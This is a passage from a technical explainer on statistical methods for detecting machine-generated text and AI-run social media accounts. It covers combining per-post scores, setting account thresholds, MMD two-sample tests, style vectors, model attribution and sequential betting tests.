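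In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) combined p-values for single sentences to detect human sentences in machine-written articles, the reverse of finding a few machine posts in a mostly human account. In one test, a human editor changed between 10% and 29% of the sentences in 18 biographies by ChatGPT. With the better of two scoring models, higher criticism detected editing in 12 of the 18 at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. The smallest p-value, corrected for the number of sentences, detected none, mainly because there were only about a hundred reference sentences of each length, so no p-value could fall much below 0.01. A moderator who relies on the most extreme post therefore needs far more reference posts than the account has posts.

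In theory, higher criticism (HC) has an advantage when the number of texts, n, is large and fewer than about √n of them carry a signal. For an ordinary account, Fisher's method can still be better. Suppose 5 of 100 posts have p-values of 0.001 and the rest look human. Fisher's statistic is then about 259, which only 0.3% of human accounts would exceed. HC is about 2.2, and Kashtan and Kipnis's simulations for documents of 60 to 70 sentences suggest that chance alone produces such a value roughly 4% of the time. With 10,000 posts, 20 of them with p-values of 0.0001, HC is better. It is above 4, which human accounts almost never reach, while Fisher's statistic is only 1.6 standard deviations above its human average.

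Research on watermarks has found a similar weakness in sums. A common watermark detector adds up one number per token. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) tested such sums on 400-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. The sum detected 87.8% of unedited watermarked texts. Replacing a random 5% of tokens with synonyms lowered this to 64.7%, and replacing the 5% with the strongest signal lowered it to 30.2%. The paper proposes a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the whole distribution of p-values with the even spread expected from human text, and proves that this test can detect weaker remaining signals than any sum can. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) also found that such tests hold up better when edits remove the highest values, although no single test was best throughout.

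### Setting the threshold for accounts

A threshold chosen for single posts doesn't work for accounts. If it flags 5% of human posts, applying it to the highest of 20 scores wrongly flags 64% of human accounts. Applying it to the mean in the faint example catches fewer than one machine account in 10,000, because averaging removes the extreme scores the threshold was meant to find. The threshold for the mean should drop from 1.64 to 0.38 standard deviations above the human average, where it would still wrongly flag slightly under 5% of human accounts.

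Jabarian and Imas recommend choosing a cap on false positives first, then setting the detector's threshold to meet it. Moderators can do the same for accounts by running the complete rule on accounts known to be human and, for a 1% cap, setting the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. This also allows for similarity between a person's posts, which formulas that assume independent posts ignore. Kashtan and Kipnis recommend calibrating on complete documents for the same reason. Their nominal 5% threshold, which came from simulated independent p-values, wrongly flagged 3 of the 18 unedited biographies. The set of human accounts needs to be large, because with 200 accounts a 1% cap depends on the two with the highest scores.

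The threshold also has to change with the number of posts. A moderator who classifies accounts as AI when the example detector flags at least 20% of their posts would misclassify 41% of human accounts with 5 posts, 13% of those with 20 posts and 0.2% of those with 100. The next table gives the smallest threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%, again assuming independent posts.

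| Posts | Flags needed | Humans wrongly flagged | Machines caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 20 | 7 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 50 | 11 | 0.9% | 92% |
| 100 | 19 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Fisher's method adjusts for the number of posts automatically, because its degrees of freedom grow with that number. For the mean, the moderator can set a threshold for each number of posts n by drawing random samples of n posts from human accounts. Accounts with very few posts are best left without a verdict, because a rule that rarely flags humans would also catch few machines with so few posts.

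Posts also differ in length. Kashtan and Kipnis compared each sentence only with reference sentences of the same length and left out sentences of about 10 tokens or fewer, on which their detector didn't work. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy show that when some results are more precise than others, the best weight in Stouffer's method is the inverse of the standard deviation. For a score that averages over independent tokens, this means weighting by the square root of the length, so a 100-token post gets twice the weight of a 25-token post.

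Joining the posts into one long text avoids combining scores. *PILOT* (2025), a system for customizing social media feeds, gathers up to 900 characters of an author's recent posts before running Binoculars and gives no result for authors with fewer than 280 characters. Joining works only if the detector can handle text that no longer reads like a normal document. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) joined the tweets of each account in a botnet and ran them through OpenAI's classifier of the time. Most of the joined texts scored near zero, so the classifier classified them as human-written.

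### TRACE-Bot, a learned combination

Researchers can compute several summaries of the scores and train a classifier to weigh them. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) runs two detectors based on token probabilities, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, on every tweet from an account. For each detector, it computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of the scores, and the share of tweets scoring above a cut-off.

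TRACE-Bot combines these ten numbers with data on the account's profile and behavior. The profile data include the name, biography, creation date and follower counts. The behavior data are a sequence of letters, each marking an original post, a retweet or a reply. TRACE-Bot compresses this sequence with a standard file-compression program, since a repetitive sequence shrinks more than a varied one. GPT-2 turns the profile text into a vector, a small neural network processes the numerical data, and a final network uses both results to classify the account.

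Wang and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. Fox8-23 has 1,140 human accounts and 1,140 bots from Twitter, with about 368,000 tweets. BotSim-24 has 1,000 human accounts and 1,906 bots from a simulation, with about 259,000 posts. The researchers trained the system on 60% of the accounts, validated it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy was 98.46% on Fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24, higher than that of all 11 earlier methods in the comparison.

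These margins are small. On the 456 accounts in the Fox8-23 test set, the reported figures correspond to 7 errors, compared with 9 for the best earlier method. Four of the 7 errors were humans wrongly flagged as bots, a false positive rate of 1.8%. The BotSim-24 figures are consistent with a test set of 200 humans and 200 bots, with 9 humans wrongly flagged, or 4.5%. Both rates are too high for a platform with millions of human users to ban accounts automatically.

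To measure what each kind of data contributes, Wang and colleagues removed one or two kinds at a time, with these results for accuracy:

| Data used | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, behavior and tweet scores | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile and behavior | 98.03% | 98.45% |
| Profile and tweet scores | 97.37% | 94.24% |
| Behavior and tweet scores | 92.76% | 78.25% |
| Profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
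| Behavior only | 88.16% | 55.00% |
| Tweet scores only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the system's reliability to combining all three, but the table doesn't support this for the tweet scores. Removing them lowers accuracy by 0.4 points on Fox8-23, or two accounts, and raises it on BotSim-24. The profile alone matches the full system on one dataset and beats it on the other. The tweet scores do carry information on their own, but at the classifier's own threshold they wrongly flag about 25% of the humans in Fox8-23 and 20% in BotSim-24.

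The profile may work so well partly because of how the datasets were built. The human accounts in Fox8-23 come from four older collections, three of them with dates between 2017 and 2019 in their names, while the bots were active in 2023. A classifier given creation dates could learn to tell old collections from new ones. The tweet scores may have a similar problem, because human accounts have 191 tweets on average and bots have 131, and the maximum of a larger set of scores tends to be higher even if the writing is the same. Using the same number of tweets for every account would remove this clue.

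In a separate ablation, removing the GPT-2 part lowered accuracy on Fox8-23 to 95.61%, and removing the network for numerical data lowered it to 91.89%. The researchers also varied the ratio of bots to humans in the training data. At three to one, the system still caught over 99% of bots on Fox8-23, but only 83% of the accounts it flagged were bots. On a balanced test set, that means wrongly flagging about one human in five. A learned rule, like a mean or a count, therefore needs an account-level threshold set on a realistic sample of human accounts.

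## How can whole collections of texts be compared?

Scoring posts one at a time misses patterns that appear only across posts. For example, an account that writes "thanks for sharing" under every thread may get an unremarkable score each time, although few people repeat themselves that much. Some methods therefore measure how similar texts are to each other. Depending on the method, similarity can mean shared words, closeness in a learned vector space, long repeated phrases or writing style.

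### A test based on similarity

A two-sample test checks whether two collections come from the same distribution. Take three posts by people and three posts from an account under review:

| Known human posts | The account's posts |
|---|---|
| "anyone watching this tonight" | "thanks for sharing this" |
| "my train is late" | "thanks for posting this" |
| "this game is awful" | "thanks for the laugh" |

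A **kernel** is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two texts are. A simple kernel for these four-word posts is the share of words that two posts have in common. The account's first two posts share three of their four words, so their similarity is 0.75. The average similarity is 0.17 between two human posts, 0.58 between two of the account's posts, and 0.11 between a human post and one of the account's.

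**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) combines these three averages:

MMD² = (average within the human posts) + (average within the account) − 2 × (average over mixed pairs).

Here MMD² is 0.17 + 0.58 − 0.22 = 0.53. If both collections came from the same distribution, mixed pairs would be as similar on average as pairs from the same collection, and MMD² would be close to zero. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest difference between a function's average values on the two distributions, across all functions in a certain class.

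A permutation test shows whether 0.53 could be due to chance. The test pools the six posts, divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, and computes MMD² for each division. The real division gives the largest of the ten values (the next largest is 0.11), so the p-value is 1/10. With three posts a side, the p-value can never be lower than that, but with four it can be as low as 1/35, or about 0.03. Larger collections have too many divisions to list, so researchers shuffle the texts at random many times and count how often the shuffled MMD² is at least as large as the real one.

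### From shared words to a trained kernel

Shared words depend heavily on topic, so researchers usually convert each text into a vector and apply a Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²).

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, vectors at a distance of σ have 0.61, and vectors at a distance of 3σ have 0.01.

The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) shows that a kernel which multiplies two classifier scores turns MMD into a comparison of mean scores. If the kernel uses only the sign of each score, the test depends on the classifier's accuracy. The first test resembles the mean rule for separate scores, and the second resembles the counting rule. A Gaussian kernel can also detect differences in how the scores are spread. Suppose that human posts have scores spread between 0 and 1, while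 an account's posts have the same mean but all score close to 0.5. MMD is above zero because the account's scores are much more alike than the human scores are.

A **deep kernel** applies a neural network to the texts before measuring their similarity. Developers train the network to make MMD² large compared with its standard deviation σ_M, because this ratio largely determines the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. For n texts on each side, the power is approximately

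Φ(√n · MMD²/σ_M − r/(√n · σ_M)),

where r is the threshold for n · MMD². If MMD²/σ_M is 0.2 and r/σ_M is 3, the power is 59% with 20 texts, 84% with 50 and 96% with 100.

### Training on several generators

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that this training becomes less stable when the machine texts come from several models. Maximizing MMD² rewards the network for placing human texts close together, machine texts close together, and the two kinds far apart. But texts from ChatGPT and GPT-2 differ considerably, so they are hard to place close together. Because a single network processes both human and machine texts, trying to do so also disturbs its placement of human texts. MMD² rises during training, but its variance rises sharply too.

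The researchers' method, MMD-MP, drops the machine-to-machine term from training. With X and X′ standing for human texts and Y for a machine text, it maximizes the average of

k(X, X′) − 2k(X, Y),

divided by its standard deviation. Machine texts still have to be far from human texts, but no longer close to each other. When testing a new collection, the researchers restore the missing term, because without it the distance between two identical distributions would be negative instead of zero.

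They tested the method on HC3, a collection of questions with answers by people and ChatGPT, and had other models generate further texts. They treated each sentence of a paragraph as a separate text. The table shows the power of four tests at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. For the first two columns, the training and test texts came from the same models. For the last column, they trained the tests on text from ChatGPT and two GPT-2 models, then applied them to text from another model, GPT-J.

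| Test | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and two GPT-2 models | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 60% | 25% | 8% |
| Mean classifier score | 88% | 56% | 30% |
| Deep kernel, usual training | 91% | 62% | 32% |
| Deep kernel, MMD-MP | 92% | 80% | 60% |

Reducing scores to labels makes detection worse here too. On ChatGPT text, the mean score does almost as well as the best kernel. On GPT-J text, MMD-MP has twice the power of the mean score, but the usual deep kernel is only two points better than the mean. Most of the improvement on an unfamiliar model therefore comes from MMD-MP's changed training objective, and little comes from using a full kernel.

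More training data also reduces the variance problem. For a mixture of ChatGPT and a small GPT-Neo model, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 3,100 paragraphs raised the usual kernel's power from 74% to 86% and MMD-MP's from 85% to 90%, narrowing the gap between them.

These experiments vary the training data and the generators, but not the number of sentences under test, so they don't show how many posts a moderator would need. They also pool sentences from one paragraph, which are related. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such dependence can make two samples from the same distribution look different, which would make the test meaningless. They suggest the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence, as a remedy.

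### When a human differs from the reference

A two-sample test detects any difference from the reference texts, whatever its cause. In the example, MMD² would still be 0.53 if a polite person had written the three thank-you posts. One person's posts nearly always differ from a pool of posts by many people, at least in topics and habits, so with enough posts the test would reject almost every human account. A moderator could avoid this by using whole human accounts to set the threshold for MMD², as for rules that combine scores.

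Song, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, propose a different solution. Their relative test compares the texts in question with a human collection and a machine collection. The null hypothesis is that they are at least as close to the human collection as to the machine one. The test flags them only if they are significantly closer to the machine collection. The p-value is

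p = Φ(−(D_H − D_M)/s),

where D_H and D_M are the estimated MMD² from the human and machine collections, and s is the standard error of their difference. Suppose D_H is 0.30, D_M is 0.25 and s is 0.04. The account is far from the human collection, so an ordinary two-sample test might well flag it. But it is only 1.25 standard errors closer to the machine collection, which gives a p-value of 0.11, so the relative test clears it.

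The researchers argue that this greatly reduces false positives on human writing that doesn't resemble the reference texts. It can't help people whose writing is closer to the machine collection than to the human one. It could also fail to flag an account that runs on an unfamiliar model, if its posts are equally far from both collections.

Song and colleagues also note that the result of a two-sample test depends on whether the reference collection is human or machine text. The test flags an account if it finds a significant difference from a human reference or no significant difference from a machine reference. Suppose a human account has so few posts that the test would distinguish it from machine text only 30% of the time. With a machine reference, the test would wrongly flag that account the other 70% of the time. A human reference is much safer for accounts with short histories, because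 the test then does not flag an account when there is too little evidence.

### Repeated phrases in the GPT-2 period

An older method looks for exact phrases that recur across a large pool of documents. In *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021) observed that GPT-2 closely imitated the frequencies of single words but repeated long sequences more often than people did. Typical repeats, such as "they had nothing to do with" and "for long periods of time", do not look artificial in a single document.

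The researchers took paragraphs from 100 popular books on Project Gutenberg and gave GPT-2 the first two sentences of each. They then built pools of at least 30,000 continuations, half by GPT-2 and half from the original books, and cut each continuation to 300 characters. In each pool, they searched for strings of at least 20 characters that occurred three or more times and were not part of a longer repeated string.

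Such a repeat is weak evidence on its own, and no document contained more than one. Half of the documents in the pool were machine-generated. Among documents with a repeat, the share was 58% when the largest GPT-2 model tested used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (here 80%). The share was 71% with top-k sampling, which draws from the k most likely tokens (here ten).

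Self-training turns this weak signal into a usable ranking:

1. Choose 20 of the repeats at random and label the documents that contain them as machine-generated.
2. Label an equal number of other documents as human.
3. Train a small classifier on these labels and apply it to the whole pool.
4. Repeat with new random choices, up to 100 times, and rank the documents by how many classifiers label them as machine-generated.

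The classifiers can learn even when some labels are wrong, as long as machine text is more common in the group labelled as machine than in the group labelled as human. In the main experiment, the researchers set aside 5% of the human documents as known human examples. With nucleus sampling, this meant that about 58% of the group labelled as machine was machine-generated, and none of the group labelled as human was. Of the 5,000 highest-ranked documents for the largest model, over 80% were machine-generated with nucleus sampling and over 90% with top-k sampling.

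Without known human text, the researchers had to draw the "human" examples at random from the pool, so half of them were machine-generated. The two training groups' shares of machine-generated text differed by only about 8 percentage points with nucleus sampling and 21 with top-k sampling. As expected, the results were worse. With nucleus sampling, about 80% of the top 100 documents were machine-generated, and around 70% further down the ranking.

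The method needs no examples from the generator, which would suit a platform that suspects a wave of posts came from an unknown model. But the researchers tested only GPT-2 models, the largest with 774 million parameters, and pools in which half of the documents were machine-generated. Their results are weak evidence of how well the method works on current models, which are much larger and have been further trained as assistants. The method also ranks documents rather than accounts.

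### A vector for writing style

A **style representation** is a vector computed from a text so that works by the same author get similar vectors whatever their topic. Researchers first developed these vectors to tell human authors apart. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations* (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024) found that they also distinguish language models from people, and models from each other.

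Their network learns style by contrastive training on pairs of writing samples. Training moves the vectors of two samples closer together if one person wrote both at different times, and further apart if different people wrote them. Someone who posts over several months or years changes topics often, so style connects their samples more reliably than subject matter does. The researchers trained one version on Reddit comments by about five million people, and the other on those comments plus Twitter and StackExchange posts. Neither version needed machine-generated text for training.

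The network can also produce a single vector f for a whole group of documents. This is useful for analyzing accounts, because some habits only become visible over several posts. For example, a rare word is weak evidence about a writer until it appears again.

To test an account, a moderator collects a few texts known to come from a suspected model and computes their vector a. The account's posts give a second vector b. The detector score is the cosine similarity of the two,

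a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This is called "few-shot" detection because a handful of examples is enough.

The researchers tested it on Amazon reviews, arXiv abstracts, scientific peer reviews, WikiHow instructions and Wikipedia text. Both the known samples and the texts under test came in groups of five or ten documents, each at most 128 tokens long. They reported a partial AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 1%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

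| Method | Five documents | Ten documents |
|---|---|---|
| Style vectors trained on Reddit, Twitter and StackExchange | 0.886 | 0.968 |
| ProtoNet, a few-shot method trained on machine text | 0.871 | 0.948 |
| LogRank, a token-probability score | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| SBERT, vectors that represent meaning | 0.621 | 0.716 |

These numbers are easier to interpret without the rescaling. A value of 0.886 means that the method catches 77% of machine groups on average over false positive rates from 0% to 1%, and 0.968 means that it catches 94%. Doubling the number of documents therefore cut the average share of missed groups from 23% to 6%.

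The vectors for meaning do much worse, which supports the claim that style is the useful signal. Training on human authors gives only slightly higher accuracy than ProtoNet, which is trained on machine text, but it avoids having to collect texts from many models in advance.

Results also depend on the kind of text. On Amazon reviews, the style vectors scored 1.000 with only five documents, even though the prompts asked the models to imitate the author of a real review. On Wikipedia text, the style vectors scored 0.801 with five documents and 0.930 with ten, which means they caught about 60% and 86% of the groups of machine-written documents.

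The experiment most relevant to social media used documents cut to at most 32 tokens, about the length of a short post. With ten documents per group, the partial AUROC was 0.912, which corresponds to catching about 82% of machine groups, and the ordinary AUROC was 0.988. A threshold that caught 95% of the machine groups wrongly flagged 5.4% of the human ones.

A moderator may find it hard to reproduce these results, because the known samples came from the same model as the machine texts under test and from the same kind of writing. Once a platform has caught one account in a network, it can use that account's posts as samples to find the rest. Matching samples are harder to get for the first account, and operators can also weaken the match by paraphrasing their posts.

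### Learning style by undoing a paraphrase

Contrastive training needs large collections of text labelled by author. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, 2026) use a different training task that does not need these labels. They define style as whatever a paraphrase changes while keeping the meaning.

In their method, LUSR, a language model paraphrases a human text. A second language model then learns to reconstruct the original from the paraphrase and two vectors, both computed from the original. One vector comes from a meaning network that stays fixed during training, and the other comes from the style network, which is trained to make the reconstruction more accurate. Since the paraphrase and the meaning vector already supply the meaning, the style network can help most by encoding the rest, such as punctuation,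 sentence structure and word choice. Training the meaning network too lowered the partial AUROC with five known samples from 0.96 to 0.91.

The researchers trained LUSR on about a million Reddit posts by 63,184 people, far fewer than the five million used for the 2024 vectors. The training task doesn't use author labels, but the researchers used authorship information to choose a varied set of posts.

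On largely the same test data as in 2024, LUSR had a partial AUROC of 0.69 with one known sample and 0.96 with five. The best of the older style vectors scored 0.60 and 0.89. At false positive rates up to 1%, the share of machine texts LUSR caught rose from 38% to 92%. The older methods' results with five samples match those from 2024, when the texts under test also came in groups of five, so the improvement probably reflects having both more known samples and more texts under test. Binoculars, which needs no known samples, also scored 0.69. The paper gives only one figure for it, so the comparison doesn't show how well an average of five Binoculars scores would have done.

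LUSR can also work without samples from the suspected model. The researchers trained the network to place machine texts from many models close to one central point, and classified texts far from that point as human. They reasoned that people write in more varied ways than language models do. On single texts from models left out of training, this detector had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary trained classifier. On unfamiliar subject areas, the classifier did better, with 0.95 compared with 0.91 for LUSR.

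This approach is almost the opposite of MMD-MP, which brings human texts together and lets machine texts spread out. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the machine-to-machine term and dropping the human one, but this worked less well, especially with several generators. The two results are hard to compare directly because the networks, datasets and models differ. LUSR's detector was trained on MAGE, a benchmark with text from 27 models, while most of the generators in the MMD-MP experiments were small models from before ChatGPT. Machine text may also be easier to bring together in a space built to represent style. Neither paper shows that one kind of text is inherently more uniform than the other.

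### Naming the model

Comparing an account's posts with samples from several models can suggest which model wrote them, but the most recent results on attribution mostly concern single texts. ATLAS, a system Ko and colleagues published in October 2026, adapts a separate copy of one pretrained language model to the writing of each model family, then finds the copy that gives the text's tokens the highest probability. It also limits the influence of any one token, so that a few unusual words can't decide the result. This limit raised accuracy by about five percentage points on new model versions.

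The researchers compared ATLAS with nine other methods, including Idiosyncrasies, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025 and which fine-tunes a text-embedding model. With five families to choose from, the two methods had these accuracies:

| Test texts | Idiosyncrasies | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and model versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New subjects | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New model versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
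| Both new | 65.3% | 74.3% |

New model versions cause far more errors than new subjects do. This limits practical use, since companies update their models often and an operator can switch to a new version on the day of its release.

Ko and colleagues combined many texts in an experiment on distillation, the training of a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". They took six student models with known teachers and attributed each student's texts to GPT, Claude or Gemini. The correct teacher received the largest share of texts in all six cases, from 63.3% to 93.6%. The most common attribution therefore identified the teacher every time, even when more than a third of a student's texts were attributed wrongly or to no family.

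A majority vote over many texts can be much more accurate than a judgment from one. If each text independently points to the right family with probability 63.3%, the majority is right 82% of the time with 11 texts and 99.7% with 101.

Voting only helps if the right family receives the most votes. An average accuracy of 74.3% could mean that four families are at 85% while the fifth is at 31.5%, with most of its texts attributed to one of the others. Pooling would then raise accuracy to nearly 100% for the first four and lower it to nearly zero for the fifth. Similarly, if a new model version resembles a competitor's, adding more posts makes the wrong attribution look more certain.

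The same happens if the true model is missing from the list of candidates. When ATLAS could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini, it attributed 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's texts and 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. These shares are as high as those for students with known teachers, but no one has publicly established a teacher for these three models. A moderator with 100 posts from an account that runs on Kimi would therefore be very confident that Claude wrote them.

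An option to reject all candidates doesn't solve this. ATLAS can reject a text if none of its adapted versions explains the text better than the original language model. It rejected 68% and 75% of the texts from two comparison models with no reported connection to the three families, but at most 0.4% of the texts from the seven recently released models in the main comparison, including Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek. With a limited list of candidates, pooling many of an account's posts can show which candidate's writing they most resemble, but not that this candidate wrote them.

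## How soon can a verdict be reached while posts keep arriving?

The methods so far take a fixed collection of texts and give one verdict. But accounts keep posting, and a moderator who waits for 200 posts leaves a machine account active in the meantime. A **sequential test** can give a verdict after any post, once the evidence is strong enough, while still limiting false positives.

### Why checking after every post causes false alarms

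Suppose a moderator compares an account's mean score with the human average and flags the account if the difference is significant at the 5% level. A single test wrongly flags 5% of human accounts. If the moderator repeats the test after each new post and flags the account at the first significant result, the share wrongly flagged rises to 14% after 5 posts, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100, assuming independent, normally distributed scores. Each test is another chance to flag a human account wrongly. The share rises more slowly than it would if one flagged post were enough to flag an account, because successive tests share most of their posts, but it still approaches 100%. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes the same problem in online experiments, where people call it peeking.

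One remedy is a threshold that rises faster with the number of posts than an ordinary test's does. The sum of n random scores usually strays from its expected value by about √n, but occasionally by as much as √(2n log log n) (the law of the iterated logarithm). An ordinary test's threshold grows only with √n, so the sum eventually crosses it by chance. *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (2015) uses a threshold that grows just fast enough to prevent this, and its test stops about as early as possible without knowing how large the difference is.

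### Wald's two boundaries

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, one of the earliest sequential tests, in the 1940s. To apply it, the moderator updates L, the sum of the log likelihood ratios, after each post. Let α be the acceptable share of humans wrongly flagged and β the acceptable share of machines missed. The moderator classifies the account as a machine when L reaches log((1 − β)/α), classifies it as human when L falls to log(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise waits for another post.

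In the earlier example with three possible messages, setting both error rates to 1% puts the boundaries at +4.6 and −4.6. The test then needs about 40 posts on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of posts and similar error rates needs about 100. The average is lower because many accounts produce clear evidence early.

Wald's test requires the probability of each post under both the human and the machine distribution, and moderators have neither.

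### Betting on the next post

Chen and Wang avoid this requirement with a method called testing by betting. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each new post, the algorithm draws a random text from a pool of human writing and runs a detector on both. Let g be the human text's score minus the post's score. The wealth W then changes according to

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · (1 − θₜgₜ),

where θₜ is the stake, which the algorithm must choose before it sees post t. With a positive stake, the wealth grows whenever the post scores higher than the human text. The algorithm declares the source a machine once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

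In a simplified version, the bettor wagers a fifth of the wealth on the post having the higher score. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If machine posts win 60% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.6 · log 1.2 + 0.4 · log 0.8 = 0.020

per post. Since log 20 is 3.0, reaching 20 takes about 150 posts on average. The number varies widely between accounts, with a standard deviation of about 120.

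If the account is human and each text is equally likely to score higher, the bettor has no expected gain, because the two possible multipliers, 1.2 and 0.8, average 1. The wealth still usually shrinks, since one win and one loss together multiply it by 0.96. After 75 wins and 75 losses, about 5% of the starting wealth is left.

A win rate of 60% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60. If scores are normally distributed, a test of the mean score over a fixed number of posts would need about 85 posts to catch 95% of such machine accounts at the same 5% false positive rate. The simplified bet needs more posts, partly because it ignores the size of each difference and compares each post with a random human text instead of a known human average. However, it lets the moderator check after every post.

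### Why the false alarms stay bounded

For a human source, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. To see why, imagine 1,000 human accounts that each start with a wealth of 1, where betting on an account stops when its wealth reaches 20. Every bet is fair, so the expected total stays at 1,000 however long the betting continues. Wealth is never negative, so the accounts that have reached 20 can't hold more than the total. On average, at most 50 accounts, or 5%, can therefore reach 20.

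The argument covers every possible stopping point at once, so the moderator doesn't have to decide in advance how many posts to collect. It requires that the wealth never becomes negative and that, whatever the earlier posts were, the next post from a human account has the same expected score as the human pool.

Wald's likelihood ratio also satisfies these conditions. Its average under the human distribution is 1, so it behaves like the wealth of a bettor who knows both distributions. Unlike Wald's test, the betting test has no lower boundary, so it never classifies an account as human. An account with low wealth just hasn't been flagged yet, which is safer than a permanent "human" label if an operator might take over the account later.

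### Choosing the stake

A fifth is the best fixed stake at a win rate of 60%. With a tenth, the bettor would need about 200 posts instead of 150. Staking two fifths would make the wealth shrink over time even against a machine. The bettor doesn't know the win rate in advance, so Chen and Wang's algorithm learns the stake from earlier posts using a method called Online Newton Step:

zₜ = gₜ/(1 − θₜgₜ), aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + zₜ²,

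θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 2.2 · zₜ/aₜ.

The stake starts at 0, and a starts at 1. When a post scores higher than the human text, z is negative and the stake rises. As a grows, each new post changes the stake less. The algorithm keeps the stake between −1/(2d) and 1/(2d), where d is an upper limit on the size of g, so the bettor can't lose more than half the wealth on any single post.

If the moderator sets a maximum number of posts, the algorithm makes a final randomized decision when it reaches that number. It draws Z uniformly between 0 and 1 and declares the account a machine if the wealth is at least Z/α. At α = 0.05, a final wealth of 10 leads to a flag half the time. The overall false positive rate stays within α, but a moderator who has to justify a ban may prefer to skip this step, even if that means missing some machine accounts.

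### What determines the waiting time

Chen and Wang prove that the expected number of posts before detection is at most on the order of

(d²/Δ²) · log(d/(αΔ)) + d⁴/Δ⁴,

where Δ is the difference between the average human and machine scores. This bound assumes i.i.d. texts and leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the waiting time scales without predicting an actual number. Halving Δ roughly quadruples the first term and multiplies the second by 16. The second term may be an artefact of the proof, because a bound that the same researchers later quote for this betting rule, with scores between 0 and 1, doesn't have it.

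The false positive limit α matters much less than Δ because it appears only inside a logarithm. In the simplified bet, lowering α from 5% to 0.1% raises the average number of posts needed to reach a verdict from about 150 to about 340.

### Allowing for differences between human writers

The basic test checks whether a source has the same average score as the human pool. Like an ordinary two-sample test, it would eventually flag almost every human account. Chen and Wang therefore test whether the two averages differ by more than a tolerance, ε.

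This version uses two bettors. One gains when the account scores higher than the human texts by more than ε on average, and the other gains when it scores lower by more than ε. The algorithm declares the account a machine when either bettor's wealth reaches 2/α. Each bettor has at most an α/2 chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance is at most α. In the bound on detection time, Δ − ε replaces the difference Δ.

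The second bettor can flag an account for writing that looks *less* machine-like than the human pool. When high scores are known to indicate machine writing, a moderator could drop this bettor and use only the first, with a threshold of 1/α.

A suitable tolerance has to be larger than the difference between human sources but smaller than the difference between humans and machines. For some detector scores, no such tolerance exists. The next table shows how far the average score of each of several collections of Olympic news was from the average for the XSum news articles. GPT-Neo-2.7B was the scoring model in the first three rows. The human column gives a range because the researchers measured the human difference once for each of the three language models.

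| Score | Human | Gemini-1.5-Flash | Gemini-1.5-Pro | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.36 to 0.42 | 2.48 | 1.30 | 3.63 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Entropy (the scoring model's uncertainty about each next token) | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa-base classifier | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

With Fast-DetectGPT, the human-written Olympic news would fall within a tolerance of 0.5, and every model would still exceed it by a wide margin. With entropy, Gemini-1.5-Pro's articles are closer to XSum than the Olympic news is, so any tolerance wide enough to avoid flagging the human news would also miss Gemini-1.5-Pro.

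### The experiments with Olympic news

For their main experiment, Chen and Wang collected 500 news items from the official website of the 2024 Olympics. They gave the three models the first 30 tokens of each item and asked for an article of about 150 words. The human pool was 500 XSum articles. They tested ten detector scores and 20 values of α from 0.005 to 0.1. They ran each combination 1,000 times, with at most 500 texts per run.

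In the ideal setting, the algorithm was given the largest possible score difference, d, and the actual difference between the two human collections, which served as ε. False positive rates stayed below α for all ten scores. The best scores, Fast-DetectGPT, DetectGPT and log-likelihood, detected the machine source after about 100 texts on average.

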